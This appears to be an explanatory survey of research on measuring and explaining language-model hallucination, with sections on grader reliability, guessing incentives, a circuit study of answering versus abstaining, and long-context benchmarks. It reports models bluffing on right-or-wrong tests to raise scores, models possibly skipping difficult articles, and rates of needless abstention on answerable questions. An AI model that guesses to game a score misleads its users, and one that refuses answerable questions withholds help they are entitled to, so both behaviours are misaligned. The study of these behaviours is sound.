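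Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1 for how well it agrees with the article. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that do. A summary with one invented detail and a summary with ten count the same if both score below 0.5.

When a model declines to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the model's hallucination rate. Vectara also publishes each model's answer rate, the share of articles it summarised, to show whether the model is skipping difficult texts. Vectara's chart of the best 25 models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

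By late 2025, the leading models' scores were too similar for the leaderboard to still separate them well. Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual on how a chip starts up, and the collection includes law, medicine and finance. The company keeps the articles private, and it also revised its instructions to the models.

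The rates rose sharply. Gemini 3 Pro, then new, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. On HalluHard, by contrast, the larger models in a family did better. A model that knows more has an advantage when it answers from memory, but when it summarizes an article, it has more opportunities to add something the article does not contain.

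As with the new version of AA-Omniscience, the change in scores is not evidence that models got worse. Within the new set, hallucination rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with article length. Models may lose track of long texts. A simpler possible explanation is that longer articles lead to longer summaries, with more claims that could be wrong, since Vectara allows a summary to be up to a fifth as long as the article. Comparing errors per claim would help separate the two explanations.

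### How reliable the graders are

Most of these results depend on one model grading another's output, so researchers compare the grader's decisions with human judgments. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took about ten hours because the students had to understand the papers first. The table shows how often the students agreed with each other, and how often three automatic graders agreed with the students' joint verdict.

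| | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The gap between HalluHard's grader and SAFE on the second question is only seven or eight claims, so the ranking is tentative. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a person agreed with HalluHard's grader 94% of the time on references and 86% on content. The person was reviewing the grader's decisions, which may have made agreement more likely.

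Many of the disagreements were about how strict to be. One answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on helping struggling learners, and added sample questions for a physics class. HalluHard's grader rejected the claim because the questions were not in the book, but the OpenAI grader and the students accepted them as illustrations of Dweck's ideas. When checking references, HalluHard's grader once rejected a real article because the citation gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. It could also be too lenient. It accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that a human reviewer thought went beyond the cited court opinion.

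Other mistakes came from the grader's search tools. SAFE checks claims against only the excerpts in search results, and it rejected a correct claim about particle physics because the supporting passage was deeper in the paper. HalluHard's grader, which can open the full text, accepted the claim. Missing context of this kind explained half of the cases where HalluHard's grader was right about content and SAFE was wrong. But HalluHard's grader also failed to confirm a genuine court decision because its search did not find the volume and page numbers.

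The grader's tools limit which models researchers can compare. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with web search because their grader could not open the links it returned. For legal claims, they also instructed the grader not to count a hallucination when a technical problem, such as a blocked page, prevented the check. A model that often cites sources behind a paywall could therefore look better than one that cites open pages.

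A grader may also check only part of an answer. Robertson and colleagues ask for an overview of about 200 words on a person or thing that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, birthplace and children. Their grader first checks whether the answer broadly matches a description of the subject, then looks for the three facts. Its judgments matched people's 79% of the time at the first step and 88% at the second. It does not check the other details individually, so an invented film role could go unnoticed. An answer that leaves out a requested fact is marked wrong on that fact, even if everything in the answer is true.

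Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Vectara researchers, found that detectors such as HHEM struggled with difficult summaries that people had labelled. Their alternative, FaithJudge, shows a general-purpose language model several labelled summaries of an article before it judges a new summary of the same article. This brought the model's decisions much closer to people's, but someone has to label summaries of every article first, which would be a lot of work for a collection of 7,700.

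Grader errors matter most when the reported rate of false claims is low. Suppose 0.5% of a model's claims are false, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the true ones. It would judge about 99.5% of claims correctly, far more often than the graders above agreed with people, but the measured rate would be about 1%, twice the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges that the models it used to find GPT-5.2's errors may make errors themselves. When only 0.8% of claims are reported false, even rare grading mistakes could account for much of that rate, or hide a real difference between two versions of a model.

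## Why language models guess instead of saying they do not know

Language models often make up a stranger's birthday instead of saying they do not know it. The best-known explanation is that pretraining produces a model that makes up rare facts, and later training stages do not fully correct this because most tests score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer. OpenAI released this argument as a preprint in September 2025. The revised version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in Nature the following April, with a new experiment on four leading models.

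### Writing valid statements and recognizing them

The argument starts with a proof by Kalai and colleagues that, within certain limits, a pretrained model that is bad at telling valid statements from errors will also be bad at writing valid statements.

They imagine a finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or an error, and a quiz that asks "Is it valid?" Half the quiz items come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities supply the quiz answers. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the answer is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". The result is

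err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the chance that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of "Is it valid?" items that the model gets wrong.
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| the number of errors.
- δ (delta) concerns the statements whose probability is above the 1/|E| cutoff. It is the difference between how often the model writes one of them and how often one appears in the training text.

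The proof treats statements above and below the cutoff separately. Each error appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|). If the model wrongly rates an error above the cutoff, it also writes that error with probability greater than 1/|E|, at least twice as often. Below the cutoff, the quiz mistakes are valid statements to which the model assigns a low probability. These make up some share of the training text, and a model with a small δ must write below-cutoff statements about as often. Valid statements below the cutoff can make up only a small part of the model's output, at most |V|/|E|, because each has such a low probability. The rest of the below-cutoff output must be errors.

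The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as in the case of a stranger's birthday. Suppose a model has no information and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the cutoff is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff, so the model labels them all errors. That label is correct for the random errors but wrong for the true date, which makes up half the quiz, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

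Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If a model wrote its above-cutoff statements too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a single factor would improve its predictions of the training text, and pretraining tends to make such improvements. They describe δ as a weak measure of calibration, but the usual measures compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure may have confidence that matches its accuracy perfectly and still have a large δ, because it no longer writes like its training text.

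### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. For these, Kalai and colleagues derive a floor on errors from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that contain the only mention of a fact. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The error rate applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training text.

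Suppose the training text gives birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the term 2/|E| subtracts about half a percentage point, and the term with N subtracts about 1.5 points. The model will get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient method can produce a model with a δ of zero and an error rate of at most about 20.1% in this example, so the floor is close to the best that such a model can do. With only 1,000 training examples, the term with N would exceed 100%, and the formula would give no useful floor.

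Single mentions can be used to estimate how many questions will be about people the text leaves out, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the mentions in the text are of people who appear only once, about a fifth of future questions will probably be about people the text never mentions. The model's errors do not have to be about the people mentioned once, since it may have memorized their birthdays.

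This floor on the error rate is consistent with some familiar successes and failures. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because training text repeats it many times, but they have more trouble with dates that appear in a single obituary. However, Kalai and colleagues point out that references to books and articles are a prominent source of hallucinations even though most publications are mentioned several times. A low singleton rate therefore allows a low error rate but does not guarantee one.

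OpenAI researchers attribute some of these other errors to models that are poorly suited to the task. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is one. The model was not missing a fact, but it works with tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. The formulas do not cover these errors because they assume that the text has none.

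In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They trained the models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements, each listing a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As they raised the share of facts that appeared only once in training from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements the models produced rose from about 0 to about 50%. This smaller increase is consistent with the theory because the models also became less calibrated.

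Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some training examples, in some cases only 5% of them. The repetition concentrated probability on facts the models had already learned and cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who developed the theory, reviewed the study for the journal that published it. The experiments used simple models and fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about pretraining large models.

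### Why hallucination is not inevitable

The original version of this theory, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, linked errors to one-off facts but did not consider questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) notes that their framework has no separate notion of truth. Under the framework's definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The newer version avoids this by sorting statements into valid ones and errors from the start.

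The analysis also counts "I don't know" as a valid response, and the floor still holds if the training text contains such replies. Adding them helps only as far as it lowers the singleton rate. A model can avoid the floor if its δ is large. For example, suppose the training text always gives a date when someone asks for a birthday, but the model always says it does not know. Its error rate is zero and its δ is 1, which cancels the other terms in the bound.

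OpenAI gives the similar example of a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a poor language model. The floor therefore applies to base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, as long as they remain calibrated. Post-training can move a model away from its training text, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it. Losing calibration does not by itself reduce hallucination, since a model that always gives the same wrong date is also badly calibrated. The model has to move probability from guesses to abstentions, and the second part of the argument is about why training may not reward this.

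### Guessing on right-or-wrong tests

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right earns an average of p points by answering and zero by abstaining, so answering is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. For example, guessing a person's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

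Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In SWE-bench, for instance, models must fix problems in software, and admitting uncertainty scores the same as a faulty fix. The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. An "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

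Language models used as graders can add to the problem because they sometimes accept long but incorrect answers, even in mathematics. A bluff may therefore score higher on average than its chance of being right would justify.

The same incentive explains how o4-mini could beat gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA accuracy while giving nearly three times as many wrong answers. For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison through a commercial model service. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. When they told it that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, which is nearly ten extra wrong answers for each extra correct one. It also overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2% right under the same instruction, so the lower accuracy in the first test had come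 from caution rather than from knowing less.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a test will score its answers. The instructions would give a confidence threshold t and ask the model to answer only if its chance of being right is higher than t. As in the Behavioral Alignment Score, a correct answer would earn one point, an abstention would earn zero and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

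At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or three points. (The 2025 preprint gives it as two, which the Nature version corrects.) If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. This is zero when p is 75%, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. The table shows the expected score from answering under four rules. Abstaining scores zero in every column.

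| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A test can create the same incentive by giving one point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, abstaining guarantees 0.75 points, so a model should answer only when its answer has a more than 75% chance of being correct.

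Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can decide whether to guess or hold back based on the size of the penalty. They also want to change the main tests, such as SWE-bench, instead of adding more specialized hallucination tests that few leaderboards include.

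The team tested whether this would make a simple method for reducing hallucination look better or worse. In the method, the model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The team ran the method on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models. Each cell of the table gives the figure without the agreement check, then the figure with it.

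| | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 43, 52 | 46, 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 5, 28 | 18, 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 2, 21 | 22, 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 7, 14 | 14, 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's net score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Stating the rule without the check also helped, and for Grok 4 it helped about as much as the check.

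With the rule stated, the check also improved scores when there was no penalty, but for a different reason. The model was not supposed to abstain, so it chose the better of its two answers. This shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, but not whether abstaining improves scores.

This remedy is limited because a model can follow a confidence threshold only if it can tell how likely it is to be right. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but with the higher penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

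### Whether new tests would change the models

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that tests influence how companies train their models. OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A company might keep its training methods whatever the public tests reward, and the experiment with the agreement check included no data on any company's decisions.

Kalai and colleagues reply that test scores influence all of development, including the choice of data, designs and training methods. A method that reduces errors but lowers a headline score is harder to adopt. This is plausible, but developers can resist the pressure. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its SimpleQA accuracy was slightly below that of the older o4-mini. AA-Omniscience already ranks models by a score that penalizes wrong answers, and a developer can add a similar penalty to its training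 rewards without waiting for others to change their tests.

Another objection is that users may prefer an answer. Someone who asks for a restaurant's opening hours may find a probable answer more useful than none, and people who judge replies for preference training may share this preference. If so, a model could learn to guess even if every public test penalized guessing. Users also seldom say how sure they want a model to be before it answers, and Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests, which have no stated confidence threshold, are closer to real use.

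They reply that the right threshold depends on the situation. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could be dangerous. A model that can adjust its threshold could offer guesses to someone who wants ideas and decline to guess for someone who needs a safe figure. In the experiment, however, models had information about the stakes only when the question stated them, and an assistant would usually have to infer them from the conversation. A model can also give a less specific answer. If asked for Kalai's birthday, a model with information only about the season could say "sometime in autumn", which is true and more useful than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that classifying answers only as correct, wrong or declined leaves out such replies.

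### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

A model may also guess wrongly about a fact it has stored. As described earlier, Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the Wikipedia facts in their test but often failed to recall them. Such failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and for a larger share in stronger models. If this holds more widely, teaching models to abstain would replace many wrong answers with "I don't know" even though the models had stored the right answers.

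When models designed to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. The difference suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored, since working out an answer or guessing well should also help with facts it has not stored. Models also became more consistent when they reasoned, giving a higher share of correct answers to the same question. If reasoning had helped only by producing more varied guesses, their answers should have become less consistent.

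The models had particular trouble with questions that reverse the order of a fact. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia article, and 74% when the question reversed it. But on multiple-choice versions, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on the reversed questions, and nine did better, so they could recognize answers that they could not produce. Reasoning cut GPT-5's recall gap from nine points to two.

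Between the smallest and largest versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, but failures to recall stored facts made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

These results are compatible with the singleton floor because Calderon and colleagues tested relatively prominent facts from Wikipedia, while the floor depends on facts that training text mentions once or never. Their study explains why a model may fail to produce a right answer. It does not explain why a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, since they told models to reply with only a concise answer and excluded the few replies that did not attempt one.

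### Signals inside the model

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the point inside a model where the choice to answer or abstain is made. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They used three sets of questions, each with both answerable and unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and some needed a document that was missing.

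Before a model writes its first token, it scores every token it could write. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Insufficient evidence". If this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

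When an answerable and an unanswerable question were paired at random, the margin was higher for the answerable one 81% of the time on average, so the models generally had usable information about which questions had no answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the models tended to answer those.

To find the parts responsible, the team put an adjustable gate on each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and on each MLP sublayer, which processes the information at each token. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed all the gates to close, and in another they pushed them to open. Parts whose gates stayed open despite the push to close promote answering, and parts whose gates stayed closed despite the push to open promote abstention. These two groups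 made up a median of 5.2% of the gated parts. The parts that promote answering tended to come earlier in the model, so the model often already leaned towards answering before the parts that promote abstention took effect.

Nguyen and colleagues then amplified each group's output up to threefold and measured both kinds of mistake.

| | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable question |
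|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplified parts that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplified parts that promote abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplification mostly reduced either needless abstentions or unsupported answers at the expense of the other, much as changing a confidence threshold would. Tenfold amplification of the parts that promote answering almost eliminated needless abstentions. Even thousandfold amplification of the parts that promote abstention did not eliminate unsupported answers, which suggests that those parts have a weaker effect.

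Removing parts gave less consistent results. When the team removed the parts that promote abstention, more decisions switched to answering than to abstaining, as expected. But removing the parts that promote answering also made models answer more often, and it made the margin much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The parts that promote answering seem to help a model recognize when it can answer, so a developer could not stop a model from guessing by switching them off.

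Reading the signals worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of the selected parts to decide when a model should abstain. The classifier was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone, and needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The classifier also beat the margin on two question sets it was not trained on, and the method worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion weights.

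The study covers only questions that have no answer or lack the information needed to answer them. It does not cover errors such as a made-up birthday, where the question has an answer but the model failed to learn or recall it. The study also examined only post-trained models, so its results cannot show whether right-or-wrong rewards are why the models favor answering.

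## What long-context tests measure

Models also make mistakes about text that is right in front of them. To measure context forgetting, researchers usually give a model a long input that contains the answer and check whether it uses it. A long input can make at least four things harder:

- finding one passage, such as the notice period in a long lease
- telling that passage from similar ones, such as the notice periods in two earlier drafts
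- combining several passages, such as the rents in 12 leases
- reasoning at length, such as following a clause to a second clause that refers to a third

A model can do well on one long-context test and badly on another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 found a single hidden fact at every position in inputs of up to a million tokens. But on GraphWalks, a test that requires following links through a long list, it scored 62% on inputs shorter than 128,000 tokens and 19% on longer ones.

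### Effective context length

A model's effective context length is the input length up to which its score stays above a set threshold. Researchers measure it by running the same kind of task at increasing lengths. It may be much shorter than the model's advertised context window.

A model's effective length depends on the task and on how the pass mark is set. GPT-4.1's was a million tokens for finding one fact, but far less for GraphWalks with a pass mark of 50%. The pass mark can be a fixed score or a share of the model's own score on short texts. Suppose one model scores 80% on short texts and 60% on long ones, and another scores 50% and 45%. The first scores higher at both lengths, but the second keeps a larger share of its short-text score. *100-LongBench* (2025) criticizes most long-context tests for not separating a model's handling of length from its basic ability.

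Developers do not always test models at the longest input length used in training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose training included a stage at 256,000 tokens, but reports scores only up to 128,000 tokens. The paper warns that these scores "do not establish performance at 256K".

### From hidden needles to "context rot"

In the best-known early test, needle in a haystack, introduced in 2023, the tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. Jain and Velingker point out in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) that a model can ignore the rest of the text once it has found the sentence.

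*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues, varied the position of the useful passage in the input and found that models used it best when it was near the beginning or end. RULER, a 2024 test, added tasks such as finding multiple needles and counting words, and showed that many models' effective length was shorter than their advertised window. The best models later mastered its counting tasks.

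NoLiMa, from 2025, removed another shortcut. In earlier tests, the question often repeated words from the hidden sentence, so a model could look for matching words. NoLiMa's questions share few words with the hidden sentence. For example, the sentence might be "Maria's flat looks out on the Eiffel Tower" and the question "Who lives in Paris?" At 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models tested scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, which would pass if the pass mark were half its short-text score but not if it were 85%.

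In July 2025 Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, popularized the term "context rot". *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The models became less reliable as the input grew, often unevenly, even on deliberately simple tasks. Chroma has a commercial interest in this finding because its software helps developers send models less text.

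Companies have since replaced nearly all the models in these studies, so the scores are out of date, but later tests still use many of the same designs.

### MRCR, GraphWalks and AA-LCR

MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart. Google introduced the task in 2024, and OpenAI published its own version the following year. OpenAI generates a long conversation in which a user keeps requesting short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs, a story about tapirs, a poem about frogs and then another poem about tapirs. The same request appears two, four or eight times. At the end, the model has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the second poem about tapirs.

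The model must ignore the story and the frogs, remember the order of the tapir poems and copy the right one. If there are eight tapir poems and the model finds them all but loses track of their order, it will pick the right one only an eighth of the time.

GraphWalks tests reasoning across a long input, which lists one-way links between points with random names. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and E→F, and the question is which points are exactly two steps from A. The model has to find that A leads to B and C, then search the list again to find that those lead to D and E. In another version, the model must name every point that links directly to a given one. OpenAI argues that a reader could solve MRCR in one pass through the text, but not GraphWalks, because each step determines what to look for next.

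GraphWalks gives partial credit. If a model names only D, everything it named is right, but it found only half of the answer. Its F-score, which combines those two shares, is 67%.

AA-LCR uses real documents, such as company reports, legal texts and government consultations. Students wrote most of its 100 questions, each about a set of documents totalling roughly 100,000 tokens on average (Artificial Analysis, 2025). For a question in this style, a model might have to work out which of four companies increased its profit margin most between 2023 and 2024. It would need to find each company's profit and revenue for both years, 16 figures in all, then calculate and compare the margins.

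Human testers typically got 40 to 60% of the questions right on their first attempt, though every question was answered correctly by at least one of them. In August 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 69%. By November 2026, Kimi K3 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* leaderboard with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. If the test still has about 100 questions, the gap between first and third is only two or three questions.

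Better models probably account for most of the rise since 2025, but the test also changed. Its documents now range from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and in August Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a grading update that slightly raised scores on the tests it covered.

Like AA-LCR, *CorpusQA* (2026) requires models to combine facts from many documents, but it tests inputs longer than AA-LCR's limit of about 100,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, scored 80% at 128,000 tokens and 51% at a million.

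### How ATLAS measures decline

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), from Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan, combined several existing tests to compare how different abilities decline as the context grows. It tested 26 models at eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million, with about 100 questions per task for most lengths.

| Ability | What the model has to do |
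|---|---|
| Retrieval | Solve MRCR with eight identical requests |
| Aggregation | Collect and combine facts scattered through the text |
| Reasoning | Solve GraphWalks |
| Question answering | Identify the passages needed to answer a question |
| In-context learning | Classify a new item after reading many labelled examples |
| Code | Answer questions about a large program, or fix it |
| Memory | Recall details from a long conversation with an assistant |

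The first three abilities are basic skills and the other four are applications. For each ability, ATLAS plots the score against length and takes the average height of the line, once up to 128,000 tokens and once up to a million. Lengths from 512,000 to a million tokens get half the weight in the longer average because they make up half of the range.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of three numbers: the average for basic skills, the average for applications, and a score from two tests of realistic tasks, AA-LCR and LongBench v2. The harmonic mean penalizes uneven results, so a model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 54 rather than the ordinary average of 70.

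ATLAS measures decline as the percentage drop from a model's average score up to 128,000 tokens to its average score up to a million. Overall scores declined by 24% on average. The table shows six models, and most of its figures are calculated from the leaderboards.

| | Basic skills | Applications | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −13% | −12% | −8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −12% | −14% | −9% |
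| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −23% | −11% | −12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −31% | −18% | −17% |
| GPT-5.2 | −33% | −25% | −21% |
| GLM-4.7, not reasoning | −61% | −78% | −60.5% |

The overall figures understate the decline because both averages include the same scores from realistic tasks, which always use documents of their original length. The figures for V4-Pro describe the preview, because ATLAS appeared before DeepSeek released the official version in August.

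Retrieval and question answering declined most. GPT-5.2 fell from 88 to 47 on retrieval and from 75 to 31 on question answering, but still averaged 98 on in-context learning up to a million tokens. GLM-5 lost 81% of its question-answering score and nothing on in-context learning. Code scores declined only slightly in nearly all the models.

These differences partly reflect how the tasks work. The question-answering task is another search task, in which a model lists the passages it needs and scores zero if it misses a required one. Many of the code questions are multiple choice, so a model that has lost track of the program can still guess some answers correctly. The code task also starts at 32,000 tokens, so its average for shorter inputs leaves out the two easiest lengths. In-context learning may hold up because a longer input contains more examples to learn from.

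### Whether reasoning slows the decline

Of the 15 models that ATLAS tested with reasoning, 11 had an overall decline below 25%. The models tested without reasoning had declines of 20 to 60%. Huang and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, because the two groups also differ in training and in other ways.

ATLAS tested three models both with and without reasoning, which allows a fairer comparison. The percentages in brackets are calculated from the leaderboards.

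| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71 to 54 (−23%) | 63 to 51 (−20%) |
| GLM-5 | 64 to 44 (−31%) | 50 to 37 (−25%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64 to 47 (−27%) | 60 to 41 (−32%) |

All three scored higher with reasoning at both ranges, but two also lost a larger share of their score. These pairs therefore provide little evidence that reasoning slows the decline. The smaller losses among reasoning models may come from other differences, such as a larger context window.

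### What else changes as the input grows

A score can fall on longer inputs for reasons other than length. In GraphWalks, testers lengthen the input by adding links to the graph, which also gives the model more to search. GPT-4.1's fall from 62% to 19% therefore combines the effects of a longer text and a larger search.

Jain and Velingker kept the length at about 128,000 tokens and changed only the difficulty. They gave models a list of about 26,000 made-up words and asked for five consecutive words in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4 succeeded 92% of the time. When they used shorter words to fit 60,000 into the same number of tokens, its success rate fell to 10%.

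Scores may also fall because some of the text is missing. Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model. According to *LOCA-bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 accepts about 130,000 tokens, so at a million tokens it would have seen only about an eighth of the text. But missing text cannot explain every loss, since DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on sequences of up to a million tokens and its basic skills still declined by 31%.

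How testers shorten an input also affects which positions look difficult. *LOCA-bench*, a test for agents, drops the beginning of an overlong input and keeps the end, so it would remove a fact on the first page that ATLAS would keep.

Another problem is that testers often pad an easy task with irrelevant text, because good long documents with hard questions are scarce. The blogger nrehiew notes in *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* that RULER took questions from SQuAD, which leading models had already mastered. The test is too easy if the padding looks nothing like the useful passage, because the passage stands out. If the padding closely resembles the passage, the test also measures how well the model tells similar texts apart.

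When a test uses real books, a model may remember the plot from training and answer without using the input. One test described in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) replaced the names of main characters in novels to make this harder.

A limit on output length can also lower scores. Jain and Velingker usually allowed models 16,000 tokens for their reasoning and answer, and running out of tokens was the main cause of failure. Raising the limit to 128,000 increased GPT-5.4's score on the basic word task from 62% to 92%, so many of its apparent reading failures had come from the limit.

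### Does length do harm by itself?

A model might find the right passage in a long input and still answer worse than it would with the passage alone. To test this, researchers can ask the model to quote the passage before it answers, then score only the questions where it quotes correctly. If accuracy on those questions still falls as the input grows, failed retrieval cannot be the reason.

A 2025 study by Yufeng Du and colleagues gives its conclusion in its title, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. Chroma's results on simple tasks also suggest that length can hurt performance even when the task gets little harder. But both studies tested models that are now old, and the size of any effect seems to depend heavily on the task.

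In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length by using texts without cutting or padding them. They gave 1,000 reading questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with a 128,000-token context window, and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. The average score was about 0.56 for texts that filled up to 40% of the window, but about 0.30 at 50%. They placed the threshold for this drop at 43% of the window, or roughly 55,000 tokens, and concluded that length itself caused it.

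Natural texts avoid the problems of padding, but the short and long texts then differ in content and questions. The short ones came from SQuAD and the long ones from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. The switch between datasets does not explain the drop, because the texts just below and just above the threshold were all stories, but the longer stories may have had harder questions.

The analysis has other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues removed every answer that scored exactly 0 or 1 before looking for the threshold. Any answer that contained the whole correct answer scored 1, so they discarded clear successes as well as complete failures. They searched for the threshold only between 30% and 60% of the window, so they could not have found one elsewhere. The study is evidence that one small model did worse on long stories, but it does not establish a general limit at 43% of the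 window.

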